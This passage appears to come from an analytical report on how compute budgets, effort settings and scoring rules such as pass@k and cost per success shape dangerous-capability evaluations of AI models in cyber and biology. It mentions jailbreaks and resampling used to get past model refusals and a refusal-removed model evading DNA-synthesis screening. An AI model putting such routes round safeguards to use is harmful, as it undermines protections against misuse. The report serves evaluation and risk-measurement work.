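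Sol scores within 3.3 points of full marks on the CTFs, so they are a poor test of whether the highest effort levels help, although scores may still differ between lower levels. OpenAI's security experts consider the weaknesses in CVE-Bench relatively straightforward. More thinking could make a model more reliable on such tasks, but the results can't show whether it makes harder attacks possible.

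ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro leave more room for improvement, and OpenAI plotted both against output tokens. It probably ran ExploitGym under both two-hour and six-hour limits because a model writes more before each action at higher effort, so an agent may complete fewer actions in the time allowed. A model could score lower at max effort than at lower effort under the two-hour limit, but higher under the six-hour one. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

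Even a detailed effort chart wouldn't fully separate the effects of effort and budget. Raising the setting makes a model think more per call, but in the software tests by Sun and colleagues it also nearly doubled the number of calls that Sol made. If the score rises, the cause might be better thinking at each step or a longer attempt. A tester could distinguish them by running every effort level with the same generous token cap and plotting score against tokens used for each level. If the high-effort curve were above the low-effort curve at 10 million tokens, the extra thinking would be a better use of those tokens. If the curves met, raising effort would only be another way to make the model use more tokens. None of the studies discussed here includes such curves for cyber tests.

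The CTFs offer some indirect evidence about the limits of computation, since GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them even with high compute. Some of those failures may have been bad luck, which would make any later model look better on the same challenges. But luck can't explain the jump from rare successes to the newer model's 96.7%.

### Where extra computation added little

AISI cautioned in its March post that its result might not extend beyond cyber, and noted that METR's work suggests continued gains at high budgets may not hold for all software tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found little gain on one software test, SWE-Bench Pro, where raising the budget from 16 million tokens, the top of the usual range, to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on average across six models. The agents rarely ran short of tokens, and most unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting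 essentially the same answer.

On Terminal-Bench, which is closer to cyber work, raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points. That increase is less than half a doubling, so the gain is about 2.8 points per doubling, compared with 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. AISI also mentions MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens there and made progress that earlier models couldn't.

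Software results differ from each other at least as much as they differ from cyber results. AISI suggests that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Cyber tasks often allow this, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. But agents on SWE-Bench Pro can also run code, so the ability to check can't be the whole explanation.

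Defensive security results also seem to level off early. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the strongest models neared their best defensive results within about 20 tool calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash made more than 100 calls and levelled off at a lower score. Dangerous capability tests measure attack, where the same study found steady gains, so a curve from one kind of security task can't be assumed to hold for another.

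OpenAI found a limit on attack as well. Sol worked in parallel for days in VulnLMP without producing a complete exploit, which OpenAI attributed mainly to the model's judgement rather than to how widely it searched. Sol had trouble deciding which leads deserved more work, turning a crash into something an attacker could use, and ruling out bugs with no security value. It got further than GPT-5.5 on one weakness, though, and wasted fewer tokens on dead ends. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, more parallel compute would mostly have given Sol more leads that it couldn't judge.

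These limits apply to particular models. Sol's failure in VulnLMP had counted against classifying it as Critical in cyber, but in September 2026, two months after that assessment, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

### Zero Energy

The hardest range AISI has reported on requires more tokens than the institute's CTF cap allows. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no route deliberately left open for an attacker. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research.

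Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run cut short by an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although it had completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is unlikely to be below about 78%.

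According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The token figure is the amount used, not the limit, but it implies that at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have failed under the 50-million cap that AISI used for CTFs, assuming the agent had behaved in the same way. A six-hour limit, like the longer one in ExploitGym, would also have stopped at least half of them. A tester using either limit would have reported a much less capable model.

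AISI says that larger budgets, better scaffolds, or a person steering the agent could improve the results. This caveat matters most for Sol, whose failures apply only to the conditions AISI tested.

A misconfiguration in the range also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The results are therefore evidence about what the Astra models can do once they have some access to a network, and much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The misconfiguration probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since Sol presumably had the same advantage.

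Other conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated protection ran on the simulated machines, but there was no human or AI security team to respond, and one Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly in the next version and test models starting from both outside and inside it.

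## Does more computation raise biology results?

Extra computation has raised some biology scores by about seven percentage points and left others unchanged. The evidence is a handful of comparisons, mostly between a standard model and its Pro version, whereas AISI has curves for ten models on 71 cyber challenges. There are also reasons to expect smaller gains in biology than in cyber, at least on the question sets that make up most of the biology tests.

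### Why a biology question may respond differently

A model that answers a biology question in a single call gets no feedback on its errors, whereas an agent attacking a network often gets it quickly. If the model recalls a cell line's behavior incorrectly, longer reasoning may build on the mistake.

SecureBio saw something similar while testing GPT-5.5 before its release. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions. The later version sometimes drew conclusions that the paper it cited didn't support. When the biologists kept asking, it repeated those conclusions until they pointed out the error. In these few cases from open-ended conversations, extra turns alone didn't lead the model to correct itself.

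Some questions do reward longer thinking. Suppose a model can answer a share K of a test from memory and a share D only by working the answer out from things it knows. For the remaining share, U, it lacks a fact it needs. When it doesn't have the answer it guesses, and each guess is right with probability g. With little thinking, it scores

K + g(D + U)

and with as much thinking as it can use, it scores

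K + D + gU

Thinking can therefore add at most D(1 − g). If K is 40%, D is 10% and U is 50%, the score on four-option questions can rise from 55% to at most 62.5%, however many tokens the tester allows. On a CTF, U can shrink during the attempt, because the agent can probe the target and learn what it didn't know.

A browser can reduce U in biology too. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about published laboratory procedures with planted mistakes. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent did best on it when it could browse the web. OpenAI blocked certain sites and checked the runs for cheating, so the agent probably wasn't copying answers. But ChatGPT agent is also a different model from the others in the comparison, so the browser may not explain the whole result.

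Thinking longer could also make the model more reliable. Each question in the virology troubleshooting test has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only for selecting every true one and no false ones. If a question has six statements and the model judges each correctly 90% of the time, it gets the whole question right about 53% of the time. At 92% per statement, that rises to about 61%. If the model's errors are careless, a little more checking could therefore add several points without any new knowledge.

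### Standard and Pro versions on the same tests

The clearest evidence comes from tests run on both the standard and Pro versions of a model, because the two share the same weights. The GPT-5.2 scores below are from SecureBio, and the GPT-5.5 scores are from OpenAI, including some from the GPT-5.6 card.

| Test | Model | Standard | Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-Class Bio | GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 63.2% | +7.0 |
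| Biochemistry knowledge | GPT-5.5 | 32.32% | 39.26% | +6.9 |
| Tacit knowledge, refusals excluded | GPT-5.5 | below 80% | 81.67% | at least +1.7 |
| DNA design | GPT-5.5 | 13.82% | 16.5% | +2.7 |
| Protein binding | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 |

The two largest gains came on tests where reasoning can help. OpenAI's biochemistry set includes predicting the products of chemical reactions and how a mutation changes a protein's stability, which a model can partly work out from general principles. World-Class Bio has 96 questions on rare specialist knowledge, including experimental design and inference from one species to another. Its questions are open-ended, so lucky guesses add little to the score.

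SecureBio put a margin of 3.8 points around GPT-5.2 Pro's score and 0.8 around the standard version's, so the true gain could be well below or well above seven points. Both versions refused about 16% of the questions, and SecureBio left those questions out of the scores. The two versions can still be compared fairly with each other, but GPT-5.2 Pro is hard to compare with GPT-5.5, which refused about 5%. GPT-5.2 Pro appears to lead the GPT-5.5 version that SecureBio tested by ten points. If every refusal counted as a wrong answer, GPT-5.2 Pro would score about 53% and the lead would disappear.

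The DNA design gain could be chance. The test has 550 tasks, and if OpenAI ran each one once, two equally good versions would differ by at least 2.7 points about one time in five. Still, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5%, higher than the 13.7% that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored at its standard setting, though both are far below the 90% threshold.

Protein binding is the clearest case of a test where models scored too low for parallel compute to help. The model has to find the one protein in five that binds to its target, but it isn't told that there is only one. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right 0.4% of the time, GPT-5.5 Pro 0% and Sol 7.6%, even though the scoring rule gave each model four attempts. The models probably named several proteins or none on most questions. Telling them how many to pick might have changed the scores more than any amount of thinking.

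The earlier biology tests of GPT-5 Pro are harder to use because OpenAI showed the results in charts and described only the rankings in the text. It called the standard thinking model the strongest performer on TroubleshootingBench, one point ahead of o3, so Pro presumably did no better there. The older o3 led on the tacit knowledge test. No model reached the expert baseline of 80% on that test or the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. If these remarks cover Pro, as they seem to, parallel compute didn't take GPT-5 past any expert baseline that the standard version had missed.

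The accidental run of GPT-5.2 Pro by two outside researchers, Mahajan and Wang, points the other way. On LAB-Bench, the public biology benchmark from which OpenAI adapted ProtocolQA, Pro scored 78.3% without tools on Fig-QA, a part that asks about figures from scientific papers. Most of the information needed to answer these questions is in the figure, so U should be small and careful reading should help. A good result on Fig-QA is therefore weak evidence that Pro would also do better on the tacit knowledge that OpenAI considers a bottleneck for novices.

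### Scores across effort levels

OpenAI ran its four laboratory-knowledge tests on the GPT-5.6 models at several effort levels. Its written comments on the charts give the highest score on each test, but not how far the lower levels fell short of it:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Best new model | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% | Sol, 55.5% | Every model is above the threshold |
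| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | Sol, 43.5% | Every model is below the threshold |
| Tacit knowledge, refusals counted as correct | 60 | 80% | Terra, 84.1% | Lower than GPT-5.5, possibly saturated |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | Sol, 48.0% | Lower than GPT-5.5, possibly saturated |

Saturation is a plausible explanation for the result on the tacit knowledge test, where the score is already above 80% with refusals counted as correct. After reading the charts in the preview edition of the card, Mowshowitz thought refusals were the main barrier to higher scores.

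Saturation is less plausible for TroubleshootingBench, where the best new model got fewer than half the questions right. The models may have stopped improving because some reference answers are wrong or ambiguous, or because the protocols depend on experience that nobody has written down, and more thinking wouldn't help with either. The drop from GPT-5.5 may also be noise, as OpenAI suggests, since chance alone typically moves a single run on 156 questions by about four points. If Sol's score still rises between high and max effort, the test isn't saturated.

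ProtocolQA has the most room of the four tests for extra computation to matter. Sol was about 11 questions short of the threshold. A seven-point gain, similar to the largest gains from Pro, would bring it to about 50%, still below the threshold. In August, OpenAI ran an updated Sol only at maximum effort and got 44.14%, less than a point above the July model's best result at any level. This is consistent with scores leveling off at high effort, although the two models are not identical and one question is worth almost a point.

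Model choice seems to have made a clearer difference than effort did. Mowshowitz read the preview charts as putting Terra about level with GPT-5.5 and Luna substantially lower. But a smaller model may need more effort to get the same answer, so a tester who compares Luna and Sol at one effort level could mistake part of the gap for a difference in knowledge.

### SecureBio's tests at one effort level

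SecureBio's question sets give the most precise biology measurements of these models. SecureBio tested the later of two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 at xhigh thinking, running each set at least ten times with OpenAI's biological content filters off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes its later tests of Sol, also with the filters off. The Sol column shows results for the model's strongest configurations, as quoted in the GPT-5.6 card.

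| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on the first three tests, and every expert on World-Class Bio except one who had answered only two questions. This limits how much a higher effort setting could add to the comparison with people, though the models still score well below full marks.

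SecureBio's virology score for Sol is two points below the 55.5% that OpenAI reported on a slightly larger version of the same test. OpenAI took the best score across its effort levels, so the close results suggest that neither tester badly under-elicited the model. They don't show how much the effort setting affected the score, because SecureBio may also have used a high setting.

Part of the increase on World-Class Bio comes from a change in the GPT-5.5 score. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI quotes SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 as 59.7%, not 53.2%. SecureBio had planned to repeat its tests on the released version of GPT-5.5, which may explain the change. The two scores for nominally the same model differ by 6.5 points, almost as much as the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2 Pro on the same test. Measuring the effect of a setting therefore requires keeping the model version, the tools and the treatment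 of refusals fixed.

SecureBio also ran Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Without Codex, Sol scored about 54% on virology, 60% on molecular biology and 68% on World-Class Bio, which match the strongest scores in the table. Codex apparently added nothing on these three tests, as one would expect if most of the missing answers were facts the model didn't know and couldn't look up.

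Repeated runs make SecureBio's averages very stable. The margins on the GPT-5.5 scores are 0.2 to 0.6 points, so a second set of runs at medium effort could reveal a gain of one or two points. The virology test has 322 questions, so ten runs take 3,220 replies. If each reply used 10,000 tokens at Sol's price of $30 per million output tokens, one effort level would cost just under $1,000. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of biology curves, at least for question sets. A cyber curve with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt can cost a hundred times as much.

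### Medical and general-knowledge questions

Tests in neighbouring subjects have better data on budgets and carry no risk of spreading hazardous information. McFadyen and colleagues included two in their main experiment. On HealthBench, which grades replies to health questions, scores levelled off within the budgets that testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests general knowledge, scores rose by about 12 points with more tokens. These results are at best a rough guide to biology tests for dangerous capabilities, since neither test measures whether a model can help someone produce a pathogen.

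The flat HealthBench result has another possible explanation. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models, a level above which differences in score are mostly error. Adjusted for length, GPT-5 scored 57.7 on it in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 a year later. Over the same period, adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer test for use by clinicians, rose from 46.2 to 60.5. If a year of better models didn't raise the HealthBench score, a bigger token budget probably wouldn't have either, even if it improved the medical advice.

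Longer answers also score higher on HealthBench, because they have more chances to mention something on the grader's list. OpenAI therefore subtracts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. Before the adjustment, GPT-5 was 7.5 points ahead of Sol, but its replies were about 1,100 characters longer. The same effect could distort a biology test with open-ended answers if a higher effort level led a model to write more. World-Class Bio is partly protected because its grading lists content an answer must not include as well as content it must include.

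The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably larger than the gain on a biology question set would be, because an agent could submit many answers and the usual score counted a question as correct if any of them was right. Some of the 12-point gain may still be real, because hard questions that can be solved by calculation or several steps of inference belong to D in the formula above.

A July 2026 study of multiple-choice questions found that turning reasoning on helped far more than enlarging the reasoning budget, and that most of the larger budget went unused. The formula predicts this pattern if a short stretch of thinking is enough to answer most of the questions in D. But raising effort may still make the same model think longer, so scores could rise with effort even if they stay flat across budgets.

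### Biology tasks with many steps

Biology tests most resemble cyber tests when the tasks are longer, because the agent has tools and can sometimes check its work. In one task from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, the agent writes code for a laboratory robot and can try it in a simulator. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a script with the wrong indentation. A larger budget could prevent such mistakes by letting the agent run the script again before submitting it.

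Some parts of the benchmark have little room for improvement. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5 without refusal training scored 0.975 out of 1 on designing DNA fragments that fit together, but only 0.15 on the robot task, where the human baseline was 0.22. It scored 0.825 on a longer task in designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers use to carry genes. SecureBio had seen results on this virology task vary strongly with configuration. That is the most direct sign that settings matter in long biology tasks, but SecureBio's remark doesn't identify which setting caused the variation.

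ReproBAIT is closer to software engineering, because the agent reads a scientific paper about an AI tool for biology and has to rebuild the tool. SecureBio reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 each recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance on average, and the version of Sol without refusal training recovered 85%. An agent can measure a rebuilt tool's accuracy while it works, so a larger budget should help here if it helps anywhere in biology. SecureBio's summary doesn't break down these averages by tokens or time.

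Refusals can prevent a tester from learning how the budget affects results. On ABLE, a protein design workflow of nine tasks, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused so often that few runs were left to analyse. Sol refused ABLE's planning steps and a test of evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The version of Sol without refusal training set a new high score on the screening test, although its method was already known and inconvenient in practice. A long run by the ordinary model would have measured only how consistently it refused. To draw a capability curve for tasks like these, an outside tester needs the developer to supply a version that doesn't refuse.

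OpenAI's virus-packaging test avoids that problem. The agent gets 5,000 protein sequences with known results, a computer with a graphics processor and access to the web, and has to predict the results for another 1,000 sequences. It can check its work by holding back some of the known results, and try a different method if its predictions are poor. Sol did almost exactly as well as GPT-5.5, and both scored far above a simple baseline using an existing protein model, which scored 0.288. Either the data don't support much better predictions, or both models settled on a similar method and stopped. In its description, OpenAI doesn't state how much time or how many tokens the models had. Repeating the test with several times as much of both would help show which explanation is right.

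## What does one success in several attempts show?

The same set of runs can score very differently depending on whether the tester gives credit for any success or only when the most common answer is correct. The right rule for a test depends on what someone misusing the model could do with one good attempt among many bad ones.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt. It fails with chance 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent it fails k times in a row with chance (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

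pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A test contains many tasks, each with its own p, and the score for the whole test is the average of this expression over the tasks. Putting the average p into the formula gives a different and usually much higher number. Suppose three models each solve 25% of a test on average in single attempts, but spread their successes differently:

| Chance of solving each task | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@12 |
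|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on every task | 25% | 68.4% | 96.8% |
| 50% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 25% | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| 100% on a quarter of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. For a given average, pass@k is highest when every task has the same p, because raising p on a task adds less to its pass@k the higher p already is. It is lowest when the model either always or never solves each task. If a tester knows only that a model averages 25%, its pass@12 score could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 96.8%.

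As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving, however small, while pass@1 also depends on how reliably the model solves them. An attacker who can retry freely would much prefer the model in the top row. Real models fall between the extremes. GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to the bottom row on SRE-Bench, where three more attempts added only 12.8 points.

Pass@k hides differences in reliability. A model that solves each task 25% of the time scores 96.8% under pass@12, only about three points below a model that solves each task 90% of the time. This is probably one reason why scores on OpenAI's CTF sets approach the maximum so quickly.

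### Estimating pass@k from a few runs

Nobody knows p in advance, so a tester makes n runs at a task, counts c successes and estimates pass@k from those. The standard unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures. Any particular k runs all fail with chance (1 − p)ᵏ, so over many repetitions of the test the fraction averages out to (1 − p)ᵏ, and the estimate averages out to the true pass@k. This works for any p, as long as the tester makes at least k runs.

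OpenAI makes 16 runs per CTF and reports pass@12. The table compares the unbiased estimate with a shortcut that puts the observed success rate, c/16, into the first formula.

| Successes in 16 runs | Unbiased estimate of pass@12 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 96.8% |

The shortcut is too low on average, and the unbiased estimate, though right on average, is still very rough for any one challenge. A single success in 16 runs is compatible with a true p from about 0.2% to 30%, which gives a pass@12 from 2% to 99%. The estimate is informative only when averaged over dozens of challenges. Sixteen failures don't prove that the model can't solve a challenge, since a model with a 5% chance per attempt fails all 16 about 44% of the time.

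OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, leaves some doubt about how the company calculates pass@12. OpenAI records the score "over the best set of rollouts" from the 16, without explaining the phrase. If it picks the best 12 of the 16 runs, any success earns full credit, and the score is equivalent to pass@16. A challenge that the model solved once would then count for 100% instead of 75%.

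### Three rules in one model card

OpenAI scored its three cyber tests of GPT-5.2-Codex in three different ways:

| Test | Runs per task | Rule | Credit for a task solved once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | 16 | pass@12 | 75%, or 100% if OpenAI takes the best 12 |
| Cyber range | 16 | Pass if any run succeeds | 100% |
| CVE-Bench | 3 | pass@1 | 33% |

OpenAI varies its scoring deliberately. It looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test consistency, so it counts every failure on that test. GPT-5.2-Codex got OpenAI's best CTF result up to that point, but a high any-success score wasn't enough for a High cyber rating, and OpenAI rated the model below High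 because it wasn't consistent enough.

In OpenAI's cyber range tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9 of the 11 scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 7. Both newer models failed two scenarios that the older one had solved. These failures may not reflect a loss of ability, because a model passes a scenario whether it succeeds in one of its 16 attempts or in all of them. If two models each had a 5% chance of success per attempt, each would pass a scenario 56% of the time, and their results would differ about half the time. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the number of successes instead of just "pass".

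### Majority scoring

Consensus@k scores a model's most common answer across k attempts, so it rewards a model for giving the right answer more often than any wrong one. When a model wavers between the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, enough samples will push its consensus score on that question towards 100% if it leans the right way and towards zero if it leans the wrong way. Pass@k requires only one correct answer, so it rises towards 100% in both cases.

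| Chance that one sample is right | consensus@11 | pass@11 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 91.4% |
| 40% | 24.7% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 75.3% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

Pass@k is nearly useless on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses at random among four options has p = 25% on every question, like the model in the top row of the earlier table, so its pass@12 score is 96.8%. Its consensus@12 score stays near 25%.

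Majority scoring is also an easy way to try to get more out of a model, since anyone can ask a question many times and count the answers. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. The researchers retrained it to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cyber. On the tacit knowledge test, taking the most common of k answers did not raise the score as k grew. The model was probably mostly consistent in its mistakes, so asking again produced the same wrong answer. Gains on questions it tended to get right may also have roughly cancelled out losses on questions it tended to get wrong.

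The human baseline on that test is also a consensus score. Its 80% is how often the experts' most common answer was right, which is usually better than a typical expert would do alone. It should therefore be compared with a model's consensus score and never with its pass@k score, because the experts did not get credit for having just one right answer among several.

### Who can tell that an attempt worked?

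Retrying helps only someone who can tell when an attempt has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much agents gained from submitting more than one answer, with and without being told whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Points added with a correctness signal | Points added without one |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
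| Terminal-Bench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The signal made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect was largest by far on the exam, probably because its agents had no tools and no way to test an answer. A coding agent can run its program and see whether it crashes, so being told the result adds less. On the exam, agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the gain, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as a long search made up largely of short answer attempts.

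Even the scores in the column without a signal are generous, because any correct submission counts. On HealthBench, the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, but on SWE-Bench Pro they tended to keep a correct answer once they had it.

A user who can't tell which answer to trust might be able to ask another model. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best of several answers recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks. If that worked for laboratory questions, a novice could get close to the pass@k score without any expertise. But when Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this on CTFs, having gpt-oss propose several possible next actions at each step and then select one, the score rose by no more than four percentage points.

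In most cyber tasks, a user can realistically find out whether an attempt worked, but in biology this requires slow laboratory work. Suppose a novice has twelve suggested fixes for a failed experiment, of which three would work, and tries them in random order. On average, the novice finds a working fix after just over three trials. At two weeks per trial, that takes six or seven weeks, plus the cost of materials. A trial can also fail for an unrelated reason, and the novice would then discard a correct answer. So pass@12 overstates how much the model helps the novice, and pass@1 slightly understates it.

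Anyone can recognise a refusal, even in biology. When the models they were comparing with gpt-oss refused a set of questions about biological threats, Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and kept sampling until they got answers. A novice could resample by pressing a button, so testers can fairly retry refusals even on a test that otherwise allows one attempt.

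### One long attempt or ten short ones

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can put them all into one attempt or divide them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on their five main benchmarks. They split the same total budget across one, two, five or ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budgets, ten short attempts beat one long attempt on every benchmark, averaged over the six models:

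| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

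The gains are largest on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where a user would also have the most trouble recognising the good attempt. To count as a success on HealthBench, a reply only has to score above the median of all the replies in the experiment, and someone asking a health question would not know which of ten replies had done so.

On the three benchmarks with tools, splitting the token budget across several attempts helped only near the top of the tested range, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although this experiment used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so a single problem can change the score a lot.

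The comparison did not include cyber tasks. Results from AISI's cyber ranges suggest that splitting a budget would work poorly for long attacks. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so an attacker who divided 100 million tokens into ten attempts of 10 million each would have failed every time. On short CTFs, splitting may work better. A tester who wants to know the best an attacker could do with a given budget has to try both one long attempt and several shorter ones. A pass@12 score from attempts that were too short can be lower than a pass@1 score from one that was long enough.

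### What one success costs

A success rate leaves out what each attempt costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success as well, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If a run costs m on average and succeeds with chance p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average to get one success, so the expected cost is m/p. Irregular gives two examples from its own challenges:

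| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known weakness | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved even though both success rates look low, and many criminals could afford either sum. The challenge with the higher success rate is also the more expensive one. Irregular allowed 1,000 steps on it and only 100 on the cryptography challenge, and a run continues to the limit unless it reaches the goal first.

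The expected cost is an average, so an unlucky attacker would pay more. At a 1.7% success rate, 59 runs cost about $224 and give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 175 runs and about $667. The estimate is also only as accurate as the success rate used to calculate it. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 60 would give 1.7%. If that is the source of the figure, the true rate could be from about 0.04% to 9%, and the cost per success from about $40 to $9,000.

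Attempts with large budgets are cheap. With runs capped at 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and under $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 steps cost under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. At $10 each, the 355 attempts in AISI's later CTF data would cost about $3,550 per model, roughly a fiftieth of the theoretical maximum of almost $180,000 calculated above.

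Suppose a model solves a challenge in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $10, AISI's average. The expected cost per success is $500. The model's expected score on the challenge would be 2% under pass@1 and about 21.5% under OpenAI's pass@12. Someone with $1,000 could make 100 attempts and would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. So pass@12, though more lenient than pass@1, isn't an upper bound on how often a patient attacker would succeed.

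The budget cap on each run also affects the cost per success. AISI, on its difficult challenges, and Irregular, on its own challenges, both found that this cost fell and then rose as the budget grew. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a huge one, the attacker pays for long runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or reached a dead end. AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost is lowest. That budget is a good point for an attacker to stop and start again, but it may be too small for a tester who wants to know which challenges the model can solve at all, because some hard challenges need longer runs.

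OpenAI already publishes some of these costs. According to the GPT-5.2-Codex card, Irregular found success rates of 80% on vulnerability research, 79% on network attacks and 49% on evading defences, at average costs per success of $5.90, $32.80 and $17.90 respectively. A success on network attacks therefore cost more than five times as much on average as one on vulnerability research, although the success rates were almost the same.

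These averages cover only the challenges the model solved. A challenge with no successes has no cost per success, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer attacks. In such cases Irregular wants testers to state how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is quite different from one the tester abandoned after $2. Dollar figures also go out of date as prices fall, so Irregular suggests publishing token counts with them.

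### When a failure has consequences

Expected cost per success assumes that a failed attempt costs only money. Irregular limits the measure to groups with modest resources that can try many targets, can retry without much risk and need only a few attacks to work. It says the measure fits badly for a skilled group, often working for a state, that wants to get into one particular live system. For that group, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a diplomatic incident, so the important measure is the chance of success within a few tries.

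The same distinction came up when OpenAI extrapolated gpt-oss's cyber score to more attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the retrained model's results on professional CTFs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

With α = 1 this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. A smaller α means repeated attempts add less, so with α = 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones. They estimated from the fit that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. (The caption to their chart gives the target as 50%, which doesn't quite match.) They thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced group working in private, for example searching open-source code for weaknesses, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system.

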